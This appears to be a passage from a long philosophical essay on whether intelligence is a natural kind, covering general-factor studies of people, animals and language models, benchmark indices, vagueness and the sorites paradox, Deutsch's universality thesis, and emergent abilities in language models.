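They also tested the method on agents that violate the theorem's assumptions. They trained the agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their average error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the length of the goals the agents could handle. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on perfect reliability, although an environment with 20 states is much simpler than a payroll office.

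The theorem lets us infer something about an agent's internal workings from its behaviour. An agent that succeeds at many long and varied goals must contain detailed information about its environment, whatever its design and however its developers trained it. Weizenbaum's program could fool people for a few minutes with a handful of tricks, but such tricks would not be enough to achieve those goals.

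But the theorem would also apply to a lookup table that lists the best action for every goal and every possible history. We could recover an accurate world model from the table's entries just as we could from a person's choices. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Someone who agrees with Block that a table can't think has no reason here to change their mind. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that, like the payroll agent, can see only part of their environment.

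The result still helps the case for a natural kind, because it explains why two items in the cluster occur together. Any agent that is good at achieving many long goals, whether animal or machine, must have information about how its world works. This connection follows from mathematics rather than from a causal mechanism, so it fits Slater's account better than Boyd's. It also comes in degrees, since the guaranteed accuracy of the agent's world model rises steadily as the agent becomes more reliable and its goals get longer.

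### Kinds and classifiers' interests

People who think intelligence is a natural kind often contrast their view with those that make intelligence depend on an observer's purposes. But Laura Franklin-Hall (2014) argues in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks* that natural kinds depend on our purposes too. Scientists' interests affect which categories they use. Chemists classify elements by atomic number, but Robin Hendry has suggested that they might have used atomic weight as well if early chemists had cared more about how fast reactions happen. Scientists who cared only about how materials behave in a centrifuge might have classified materials by density.

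This creates a problem for realists, who hold that facts about which kinds are natural do not depend on us at all. We learn what the natural kinds are by looking at the categories that successful sciences use. If our interests shaped those categories but had no effect on the kinds, the two would match only by remarkable luck. Realists might reply that scientists with the wrong interests would fail and have to change their interests. But Franklin-Hall points out that someone who cared only about the coarsest patterns could predict and explain those patterns well, and would never discover a mistake.

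Franklin-Hall identifies natural kinds with "categorical bottlenecks", categories that would serve a wide range of agents with different aims and abilities. In our world many properties cluster together, so agents who want very different things often need the same categories. Bird-watchers, epidemiologists and geneticists, for example, all use biological species. By contrast, a category containing just three ceiling fans and a particular geranium would be very useful to someone whose only aim in life was to pick out those four things, but it obviously isn't a natural kind.

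On this view, observers' interests affect whether it is worth grouping ravens with chimpanzees, but not whether a raven waits for better food. This is close to Dennett's position, in which observers choose a stance but don't determine how well it works. The remaining difference is that a natural kind has to be useful to many sorts of observer, while a particular attribution of intelligence may be useful to only one.

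If Franklin-Hall is right, intelligence is a natural kind to the extent that people with different purposes would do well to use the same category. For human employees, one judgement often serves both the accountant and the programmer, because a bookkeeper who can trace a rounding error can usually cope when someone renames the columns. The payroll agent had only one of these abilities, so a category that works well for the accountant may mislead the programmer.

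## Whether abilities cluster in people, animals and AI systems

People who know a lot of words also tend to be better than average at arithmetic, remembering lists and solving puzzles with shapes. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904, and researchers have since found it in many cultures and with many sets of tests. They call it the positive manifold, because nearly all the correlations between the tests are positive. So the abilities that might make intelligence a natural kind do occur together in people. It is harder to say why they do, or whether animals and AI systems show the same pattern.

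### How to extract a general factor

A correlation of 1 between two tests means that scores on one rise in a straight line with scores on the other, and a correlation of 0 means that there is no such relation. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Suppose that a large group of people take four tests, with these correlations:

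| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Memory | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Memory | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Puzzles | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Spearman proposed that each score depends on one general quantity, plus something specific to the test. If so, each test has a "loading", which is its correlation with the general quantity, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. We can find the loading for vocabulary by multiplying its correlations with arithmetic and memory, dividing by the correlation between those two, and taking the square root, which gives √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42), or 0.8. The other loadings are 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for memory and 0.5 for puzzles, and their products reproduce the whole table. Real tables never fit this well, so researchers use a computer to find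 the loadings that fit best.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the general factor accounts for. The squares here are 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25, which average about 44 per cent. Ilić and Gignac give 40 to 50 per cent as typical for people.

Many researchers instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible, including variation that belongs to only one test. On the same table, the first principal component accounts for 57 per cent of the variation. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable, although people often quote them side by side.

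### The same correlations without a common cause

A single ability may cause people to do well or badly on all four tests, but at least two other explanations predict the same correlations.

One explanation for the correlations between tests is that different tests require some of the same mental processes. Suppose one test requires attention and vocabulary, another vocabulary and a grasp of shapes, and a third a grasp of shapes and attention. If these three processes are unrelated and equally important, every pair of tests will correlate at 0.5, because any two tests share one of their two processes. The general factor will account for half of the variation in scores, even though no process contributes to all three tests. Godfrey Thomson made an argument of this kind against Spearman in 1916. In the modern version, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016), the processes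 that control attention and working memory matter most, because very different kinds of tests require them.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed the other explanation, called mutualism, in 2006. They assumed that each ability has its own natural limit, unrelated to the others, but that progress in one ability helps the others grow. Suppose there are only two abilities, memory and vocabulary, and each eventually reaches its own limit plus a quarter of the other's level. A child whose limits are 90 for memory and 60 for vocabulary will end up at 112 and 88. Another child with the same vocabulary limit but a memory limit of only 30 will end up at 48 and 72. The first child has the larger vocabulary only because of her better memory. Across many children with unrelated and equally varied limits, the two abilities will correlate at 0.47, about the average for real tests.

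Under both explanations, the general factor is a statistical regularity, as Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. General factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, and they help predict people's education, job performance and health. This is evidence that the cluster is stable enough to be a natural kind on Slater's account. Boyd's account also requires a mechanism, which mutualism would supply.

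### Mice, dogs and chimpanzees

Researchers have looked for a general factor in animals too, usually with far fewer subjects. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding their way through water and learning to avoid a bright light. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variation. In 2016 Rosalind Arden and Mark Adams tested 68 border collies on getting round barriers to reach food, following a pointing finger and choosing the larger of two portions. They also found a general factor, but it accounted for only 17 per cent of the variation.

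The results for chimpanzees conflict. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2010) tested 106 chimpanzees on 15 tasks and found two factors, one of them for spatial tasks, instead of one general factor. William Hopkins and colleagues (2014) gave 99 chimpanzees a similar set of tasks and found a general component. With samples of this size, the number of factors found can depend on a few unusual animals or on the choice of statistical method.

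An animal can also do well or badly on many tasks for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A nervous mouse may learn slowly in every new apparatus, and a very hungry dog may hurry through every test that ends in food. The animal studies make it plausible that some abilities cluster in other species, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for people. These studies also compare members of one species with each other, so they do not show whether the same cluster recurs across species, as Fettahoğlu claimed it does in crows and apes.

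### Factor analyses of language models

To study AI in this way, researchers treat each language model as a test-taker and each benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, as a mental test. Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks in an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but they concluded that three factors described the scores better than one, and interpreted these as reasoning, comprehension and the basic skill of predicting text. They warned that their statistical model fitted rather poorly, as one might expect with so few language models.

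Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample, with 591 models and 12 tests of mathematics, reading, common sense and knowledge. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation, and a smaller factor covered knowledge and reading. They had predicted four smaller factors beneath the general one, but that structure gave impossible results, and they arrived at the final one after exploring the data.

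Later studies also found that one dimension accounts for most of the variation in scores. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one principal component accounts for 75 per cent of the variation across eight tests of how well models handle Danish. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that also accounts for 75 per cent, based on 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science). Among those 19, the first principal component accounted for 90 per cent.

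| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three correlated factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66%, plus a smaller one |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% |

Because the methods differ, it is fairer to compare models with people using the average correlation between tests. If 12 tests have an average correlation of *r*, their first principal component accounts for at least (1 + 11*r*)/12 of the variation. This minimum is about 75 per cent for the 591 models and 50 to 54 per cent for people at typical correlations. So language models' scores cluster more tightly than people's.

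Some of the difference comes from the tests. A computer program doesn't get tired, so researchers can ask it thousands of questions and measure its performance with very little random error. Ilić and Gignac found that the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63 when they used only the six shortest tests. They also didn't test spatial ability, which any broad assessment of people would include.

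The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found are less of an exception than they appear. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with predicting text, so one could add a general factor above all three, as psychologists do for people. The same scores can be described as three related abilities or as one general ability with some specialities. Serpico mentions a similar criticism of research on people, that technical choices can determine whether an analysis produces a general factor.

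Tests that look alike to a person may make quite different demands on a model. In Ilić and Gignac's table, knowledge of health correlates at 0.98 with knowledge of law, ethics and philosophy, while the lowest correlation, 0.35, is between two sets of elementary mathematics questions. Both sets are short, so chance affects the scores, but correcting for this with the study's own reliability figures raises the correlation only to about 0.44.

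### Why scores might rise together

Language models' scores on different tests could correlate strongly even if the models had no general ability, because later models are usually better than earlier ones at almost everything. Similarly, ten-year-olds are better than five-year-olds at both reading and running. If we tested children of all ages together, reading and running would correlate strongly, even if good readers were no faster than other children their age.

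Krakauer checked for this by estimating how each benchmark's scores rose with release date and analysing only how far each model was above or below that trend. All the correlations stayed positive, and the first component still accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, so release date explains only a small part of the general factor. But models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size and training budget.

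Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that model size is the main problem. Language models predict text better as they get larger, following a regular pattern called a scaling law, and no such law holds for people. If we ignore this, the dominant factor may mostly reflect model size. When Kearns built a statistical model that treats size as a cause of several separate abilities, the dominant factor disappeared, and the estimated abilities predicted scores on new benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws did.

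The evidence on size is mixed, however. Among the models Ilić and Gignac studied, the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values) correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. Even allowing for a curved relationship, size accounts for only about a third of the differences in scores on that factor. Some of the rest may come from the amount and quality of the training data.

Shared ancestry is another difficulty, because many of the models on public websites are modified copies of a few original ones. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing their names, but two models with different names can have the same ancestor. Their 591 models are therefore less independent than 591 unrelated people would be. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers watch and work to raise scores on all of them at once.

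A general factor found across models is also weak evidence about what happens inside any one of them. Schools with more money tend to have better libraries, laboratories and sports fields. A factor analysis of many schools would therefore show a strong general factor with a real common cause, money, even though no school has a single facility that serves as all three. Likewise, a large training budget may improve a model's performance in coding, law and chemistry through separate processes. Factor analysis alone can't distinguish this from a single process that contributes to all three.

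The general factor also depends on which systems the studies include, and they all include only language models. If they added chess programs and route planners, which excel at one task and score zero on the others, many of the correlations would fall. A general factor among language models is therefore not evidence that all intelligent machines belong to one natural kind.

### Is the general factor weakening?

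Krakauer thinks language models are becoming more specialised. He found that the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77 per cent among those released in the following six months. He suggests that developers at first all took the same approach of training ever larger models, then began to try different designs and concentrate on particular skills such as coding.

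This would be an important finding, but each group had only seven models. His statistical tests show that each group has a general factor, but they don't show that the two percentages really differ, and a single unusual model could account for much of the drop. He found signs of a second factor among the reasoning models that came later, which work through a problem at length before answering. But he had complete scores for only four of these and says this is too few to confirm it.

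Krakauer also argues that models trade one ability for another, but the negative correlations he cites are not evidence of this. When he removed the general component from the scores, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. All five benchmarks contribute about equally to the general component, so removing it leaves each model with five scores that add up to roughly zero. Any scores above zero must be offset by others below it, which forces the average correlation to be about −0.25 whether or not models trade abilities.

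The remaining correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and advanced science still correlated, as did school arithmetic and coding. Burnell and colleagues found better evidence of a trade-off. Models given extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text. Because the study compared different models, another difference between them could explain the result, but we would expect it if training can change one ability without raising the others.

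### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because benchmark scores tend to rise together, one can try to summarise a model's performance with a single number, as the research organisation Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. Averaging the scores would not work, because new models are seldom tested on the old, easy benchmarks and old models were never tested on the new ones.

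A model has one capability, *C*. A benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Suppose α is 1 and a model has a capability of 2. It should score 73 per cent on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and 27 per cent on one of difficulty 3. A model with a capability of 3 should score 88 and 50 per cent on the same two benchmarks. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the actual scores. Benchmarks with scores for both old and new models link the two generations, so the index can compare models that have no benchmark in common. The units are arbitrary, like degrees on a thermometer, and Epoch fixes them by choosing values for two reference models.

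The index assumes one dimension, so it can't be evidence that there is only one. It would give every model a single number even if coding and chemistry were unrelated, though it would then predict scores poorly. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch used principal component analysis to look beyond the first dimension. The next dimension separated models that did relatively well on long tasks with tools from those that did relatively well on mathematics and images. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, so he called it "Claudiness". Because this dimension follows one company's products, it probably reflects what that company chose to work on rather than a basic division within intelligence. It is still useful for choosing a model for a particular job.

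### Strange intelligence

Other researchers doubt that a single scale makes sense for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter did, by success at many goals in many environments. But they think it varies along an enormous number of dimensions, with no natural way to decide how much each should count. This is the same problem that made the navigator and the forecaster change places.

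They call a system's intelligence familiar if it resembles ours and strange if it doesn't. They argue that AI systems will probably remain strange, with superhuman abilities in some areas and surprising failures in others. They discuss image classifiers, programs that can mislabel a picture after someone changes it in ways no person would notice. Critics concluded that the programs understood nothing, but later experiments suggested that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that we lack general intelligence.

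Those experiments are several years old, but language models have shown similar problems. Kearns cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, greatly altered models' scores. The payroll agent's difficulty with renamed columns is the same kind of failure. Particular weaknesses may disappear in the next model, so the argument does not depend on any one of them. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) report in *Xeno-Interpretability* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also holds that machine and human intelligence are not directly comparable on a single scale.

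Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that whether an intelligence is strange depends on who "we" are. But an uneven set of abilities, such as a model being able to write a program but not read a diagram, doesn't depend on the observer.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel go too far when they suggest, following the psychologist Howard Gardner, that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people. The positive manifold is strong evidence against that. Their claim about AI may seem to conflict in the same way with the factor analyses of language models, but it doesn't have to. Suppose that three models and a typical adult take the same three tests, with these scores out of 100:

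| | Coding | Law questions | Reading diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest model | 30 | 40 | 5 |
| Middle model | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Newest model | 90 | 80 | 15 |
| Typical adult | 5 | 30 | 90 |

Among the models, every pair of tests has a correlation of exactly 1, so one factor accounts for all the variation. Yet none of the models has abilities like the adult's. Factor analysis can't reveal this because it uses only the differences between models, not their average score on each test. The newest model beats the adult by 62 to 42 if the three tests count equally, but the adult wins by 61 to 43 if reading diagrams counts three times as much as each of the others. So a single scale that is excellent for comparing language models can be almost useless for comparing them with people.

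Tools make the comparison harder still. Krakauer notes that most benchmarks in his study were designed for models without tools, and compares this to testing literate people without letting them write anything down. A calculator can remove a weakness in arithmetic without changing the model, so how uneven a system's abilities appear depends partly on whether we count its tools as part of the system.

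### What would separate the two readings

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, argue that researchers tend to interpret such results according to what they already believe. Those they call "realists" think intelligence is one universal capacity. They regard steady improvement across many tasks as progress toward it, and failures as engineering problems. "Pluralists" regard the same improvement as success on particular benchmarks, and the failures as signs of a fundamental difference. Oldenburg and colleagues admit that the label "realist" combines two claims, that intelligence is real and that it is one thing.

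Realists and pluralists can disagree even about ants. Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of how far and in which direction they have walked, which works very well on bare ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Realists say that ants and people have different approximate solutions to the same problem, planning a path. Pluralists reply that only an outside observer would describe it as the same problem. But Oldenburg and colleagues point out that pluralism has a problem too, because if every successful adaptation counts as a form of intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

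Both sides can explain correlations between benchmarks, so finding more of them won't settle the dispute. An experiment on two copies of the same model could do more. Researchers could train one copy on competition mathematics and the other, for equally long, on ordinary text, then test both on tasks that have little in common with mathematics, such as drafting a contract, reading a diagram or learning to use an unfamiliar program. The copies would have the same size, original training data and release date, so none of these could explain a difference in their results.

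If there is a common ability and the training improves it, the copy trained on mathematics should do better on most of these tasks, especially those with high loadings on the general factor. If models instead have many separate abilities that usually improve together because developers work on all of them, only performance on mathematics and closely related tasks should improve. Researchers could also disable small parts of a model and record which abilities decline. If the damage reliably lowered unrelated abilities together but left basic skills such as grammar intact, that would be evidence of a shared mechanism, which correlations between models can't provide.

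Even a large transfer would not show whether the model's intelligence is of a familiar kind. To find out, researchers would need pairs of tasks, such as tracing a rounding error and coping with renamed columns, where people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. They could then check whether the same is true of models, and whether a model's scores on the two tasks are about as close as a bookkeeper's would be.

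## Whether a threshold separates intelligent from unintelligent systems

Even a tight cluster of abilities can have vague boundaries, so anyone who believes that a line separates intelligent systems from all others needs a further argument. They also have to answer the sorites paradox, the ancient puzzle about where to draw a line through a series of cases that each differ only slightly from the next.

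### A row of small steps

A row of 1,001 systems could run from an experienced bookkeeper to a thermostat, with each system lacking one small ability that the previous one has. The second system can do everything the bookkeeper can except recognise one particular tune, and the third also can't name the capital of Peru. Nobody thinks that forgetting a tune could make an intelligent person unintelligent. But if no single loss can make the difference, the second system is intelligent because the bookkeeper is, the third is intelligent because the second is, and so on down to the thermostat. The same reasoning in reverse, starting from the assumption that the thermostat isn't intelligent, would show that the bookkeeper isn't either.

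Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, because the original version was about grains of wheat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), it needs a series with a clear case at each end and only slight differences between neighbours, ordered by whatever decides whether the word applies. We could remove the same thousand abilities in many orders. Any of them would produce the paradox if the steps were small, though removing reasoning first and tunes last would lead to the doubtful cases much sooner.

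Most philosophers think the argument contains a mistake, but they disagree about what it is. Supervaluationists hold that there is no fact about whether systems in the middle of the row are intelligent. Our use of "intelligent" allows many exact definitions, and a statement is true only if it is true on all of them. The bookkeeper is intelligent on every acceptable definition, and the thermostat is intelligent on none. If the payroll agent is intelligent on some and not on others, it is neither true nor false that it is intelligent. Every definition makes some system the last intelligent one in the row, so it is false that one small loss never matters. But the last system differs between definitions, so it is not true of any particular system that it is the last. One odd consequence is that "the agent is intelligent or it isn't" is true even when neither half of it is true.

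Other philosophers say that truth comes in degrees. Suppose "this system is intelligent" is completely true of the bookkeeper, completely false of the thermostat, and 0.001 less true at each step between them. Under the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz's rules, "if this system is intelligent, so is its neighbour" is then 0.999 true. This explains why every step looks acceptable even though the thousand small shortfalls add up to a false conclusion. It is harder to explain why "the payroll agent is intelligent" should be 0.62 true and not 0.61. The usual rules also imply that if this statement is half true, it is half true that the agent both is and isn't intelligent.

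Timothy Williamson (2016) keeps traditional logic's assumption that every statement is either true or false, which he calls bivalence, and concludes that there is a sharp line in the row that nobody can locate. Suppose it falls between systems 412 and 413. Someone who calls system 412 intelligent is right, but only by luck, because they would have said the same about 413. In Williamson's view, the way people use the word determines where the line is, but nobody can know all the facts about that use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that even supporters of this theory find it intuitively implausible.

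Williamson's theory of vagueness puts a sharp line between intelligent and unintelligent systems, but that line would not support the view that intelligence is a natural kind. If people had used the word "intelligent" a little more generously, the line would have been somewhere else, even though the systems were the same. In Delia Graff Fara's version of the theory, the line also moves with the speaker's interests, so it is both sharp and observer-relative. A sharp boundary therefore need not be a natural one, and we need evidence about the systems themselves to find a natural boundary.

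### Mechanism, performance and consequences

Someone who believes in a natural boundary can reply that one step in the series may not be small, because a system might lose something that looks minor but that many of its other abilities depend on.

A threshold could be a change in mechanism, such as a new process appearing inside the payroll agent during training. It could be a jump in performance, such as the agent going from repairing almost no faults to repairing almost all of them. It could also be an abrupt change in consequences, such as the firm deciding to stop checking the agent's work. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, the firm may stop checking when the agent's success rate rises only from 98 to 99.5 per cent. People often offer evidence for one kind of threshold as if it were evidence for another.

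### Universality and explanation

Computing has some clear thresholds of mechanism. Suppose we build circuits from AND gates, which output 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR gates, which output 1 if at least one input is. However many gates we connect, changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0. So we can't build a circuit that outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ, which we need for adding binary numbers. But if we also have NOT gates, which reverse their input, we can build a circuit for any finite table of inputs and outputs.

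Whole computers have a similar threshold. Once a machine has a suitable set of basic operations, it is universal, so it can run any other computer's programs given enough memory and time. Universality can't be the boundary of intelligence, because an ordinary laptop is universal, and so is a large enough grid in Conway's Game of Life.

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks minds have their own threshold. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he uses "thinking" only for processes that can create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that thinkers do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses. A chess program searches for moves that lead to a goal its programmers chose, whereas a thinker might decide to lose, or invent a different game. Deutsch calls an artificial thinker of this kind an "AGI". He argues that thinking is a form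 of computation and that human brains are universal computers, so people could understand anything an AGI could if they had enough memory and speed.

One objection is that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gives the example of a kindergarten child who could learn the rules for manipulating the symbols of logic. He could then perform any computational operation, but without any idea why he was doing it.

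Deutsch's account of apes also shows that universal hardware can't be what separates thinkers from other systems. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could make the necessary changes to its neurons. The difference between apes and people would then be in their programs. Mathematicians have proved that computers become universal at a definite point. The claim that programs for creating explanations do too rests on an analogy with that result, and nobody has proved it.

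It is also hard to tell which side of Deutsch's line a system is on. Patel asks about a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps on a door handle to open the door, although it has never seen another cat do so. This looks like guessing an explanation and testing it. Deutsch replies that the cat's genes supply a very sophisticated program for dealing with unfamiliar places, which would lead another cat to do the same thing. He says that telling a frightening story around a campfire takes much less sophisticated programming but requires creativity, which no animal has.

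Patel also notes that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and asks whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch thinks nearly all of them could, after learning the necessary culture. He compares them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Deutsch may be right about both the cat and the adults, but his theory is very hard to test if every clever animal is following an inborn program and nearly every person who fails has just not learned enough. Even his threshold seems blurred at the lower end, because he grants that some people with severe brain damage can't do what an ape can, and that there is little difference between cases just above and just below the point where damaged hardware is to blame.

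David Deutsch doubts that any fixed test could reveal an AGI, partly because an AGI might refuse to take it. But Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that a future model might solve quantum gravity and explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it, and The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch would find this convincing. Success would put the model well above the threshold, but failure would not show that it fell below, since almost no one who can think could solve quantum gravity.

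Deutsch's theory suggests a more useful test. If the ability to create explanations is all or nothing, a system that can create them in one field should be able to do so in any other, given enough time and memory to learn about it. Suppose a system kept producing new explanations in mathematics but never explained why a payroll office makes the same mistake every month, however much it learned about the office. That would be evidence against the theory, provided Deutsch had agreed in advance that the system's mathematical work counted as explanation.

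### People and other apes

People have travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks. Culture could be responsible for much of this enormous difference in consequences, so the difference in mental mechanism need not be equally large.

Deutsch thinks there is a difference in mechanism and that it first mattered for imitation. Someone watching a neighbour make a fire sees him cut a groove in some wood and gather dry kindling. To copy him, she has to guess what each action is for, or she won't know which ones to leave out. Deutsch claims that no other living ape can copy complicated new behaviour this way, but that our ancestors could before modern humans existed. Yet for hundreds of thousands of years they made almost no progress. His explanation is that their cultures taught everyone to fear new ideas, and that the human brain evolved because it was good at preserving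 knowledge, with innovation playing little part.

If this is right, the mechanism appeared long before its most spectacular consequences. But the evidence is thin, because we can learn little from ancient tools about what people thought of new ideas. Progress might equally have been slow because early people were less inventive than we are, or because their groups were too small to develop and keep many inventions. The writer Matt Ridley, whom Deutsch cites, stresses the effect of population. Deutsch replies that population has never been the most important factor, and gives ancient Athens as an example.

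Culture could turn a small mental difference into a large practical one. Suppose that each generation invents one new technique and passes on a fixed share of the techniques it knows. If it passes on half of them, the group will eventually have two techniques. If it passes on 90 per cent, it will have 10, and at 99 per cent, 100. So somewhat better copying can give a group ten times as many techniques, even if its members are no more inventive. If old techniques also help people invent new ones, the number may keep growing.

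This shows only that culture could explain much of the gap. Researchers could test whether it does by giving young apes and children the same teaching and comparing how much they learn from watching others. Any remaining difference would be hard to explain by culture.

The gap between living species doesn't show that there was ever a sharp step between them, because the intermediate species are extinct. Each of us could in principle trace a line of mothers back to an ancestor we share with chimpanzees. If the ability to create explanations is all or nothing, some daughter in that line had it and her mother didn't. If it comes in degrees, there need not have been such a pair. We are unlikely to learn from fossils and tools which is true.

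### Sudden gains in language models

Language models let researchers test many of the intermediate cases. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As model size increases, scores on tests of such an ability stay near random guessing and then rise sharply.

On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero at sizes below 13 billion parameters, where scores rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way at 68 billion. On a test of general knowledge covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

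Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem has ten steps, each with the same probability *p* of being right, and an error in one doesn't affect the others. The probability of getting all ten right is *p*¹⁰.

| Probability that each step is right | Average number of steps right | Probability that all ten are right |
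|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

If a model's chance of getting each step right rises steadily with its size, a researcher who gives credit for each correct step will see steady progress, while one who gives credit only for a perfect answer will see almost none at first and then a steep rise. Quanta Magazine describes how Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored addition problems with partial credit and found that larger models got more and more of the digits right.

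Wei and colleagues had already recognised the problem with all-or-nothing scoring, but thought it was at best an incomplete explanation. Some of their jumps were on multiple-choice tests, where there is no series of steps whose probabilities multiply. But these tests can hide gradual progress too. Suppose a model always picks the answer it gives the highest probability, and the most probable wrong answer has a probability of 0.30. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.29 to 0.31 as models get larger, the model's choice changes from wrong to right. Scores on the whole test will jump if this happens to many questions at about the same model size. Wei and colleagues' own data support part of the reply, because on six of their tasks the probability of the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores were still close to chance.

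A jump that comes from the scoring can still matter to the people who use a model, so there could be a threshold in the consequences of using it even if there is none in how it works. If an agent gets nine of the ten steps in a payroll repair right, it may still pay everyone the wrong amount. For the firm, the difference between 0.35 and 0.90 in the last column is large, although the agent's reliability at each step has improved only from 0.90 to 0.99.

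Poor performance does not show that a model lacks the right mechanism. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters, without the design changes they had suggested.

### Which transitions survive a change of metric

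Later research supports Schaeffer's reply for some jumps but not all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. They found that some abilities appear only when the loss falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains even with continuous metrics. If they are right, this may explain why arithmetic appeared at different sizes in GPT-3 and LaMDA, because the two families could have reached the same loss at different sizes.

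Strict scoring can create a false jump in ability, but *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a real one. If researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, some copies may learn an ability while others don't, with few in between. Suppose 10 per cent of small models learn it, 50 per cent of medium ones and 90 per cent of large ones. The average score will rise smoothly with size and hide the jump, even though no single model has half of the ability.

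The clearest evidence of a threshold in mechanism comes from inside the networks during training. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), Olsson and colleagues measured how much better 34 models predicted text when given more of the preceding text. Early in training, the improvement was less than 0.15 nats, meaning the additional text raised the probability of the correct next token (a word or part of one) by a factor of less than 1.2 on average. After about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, the improvement rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats, or a factor of about 1.5, in every model with more than one layer.

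At the same time, the networks formed circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier appearance of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned Mrs Gardner once, they make "Gardner" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. Because nats are a continuous measure, Schaeffer's objection does not apply. The need for a second layer also resembles the need for NOT gates. But a network with only two layers can cross this threshold, so the threshold can hardly be the boundary of intelligence.

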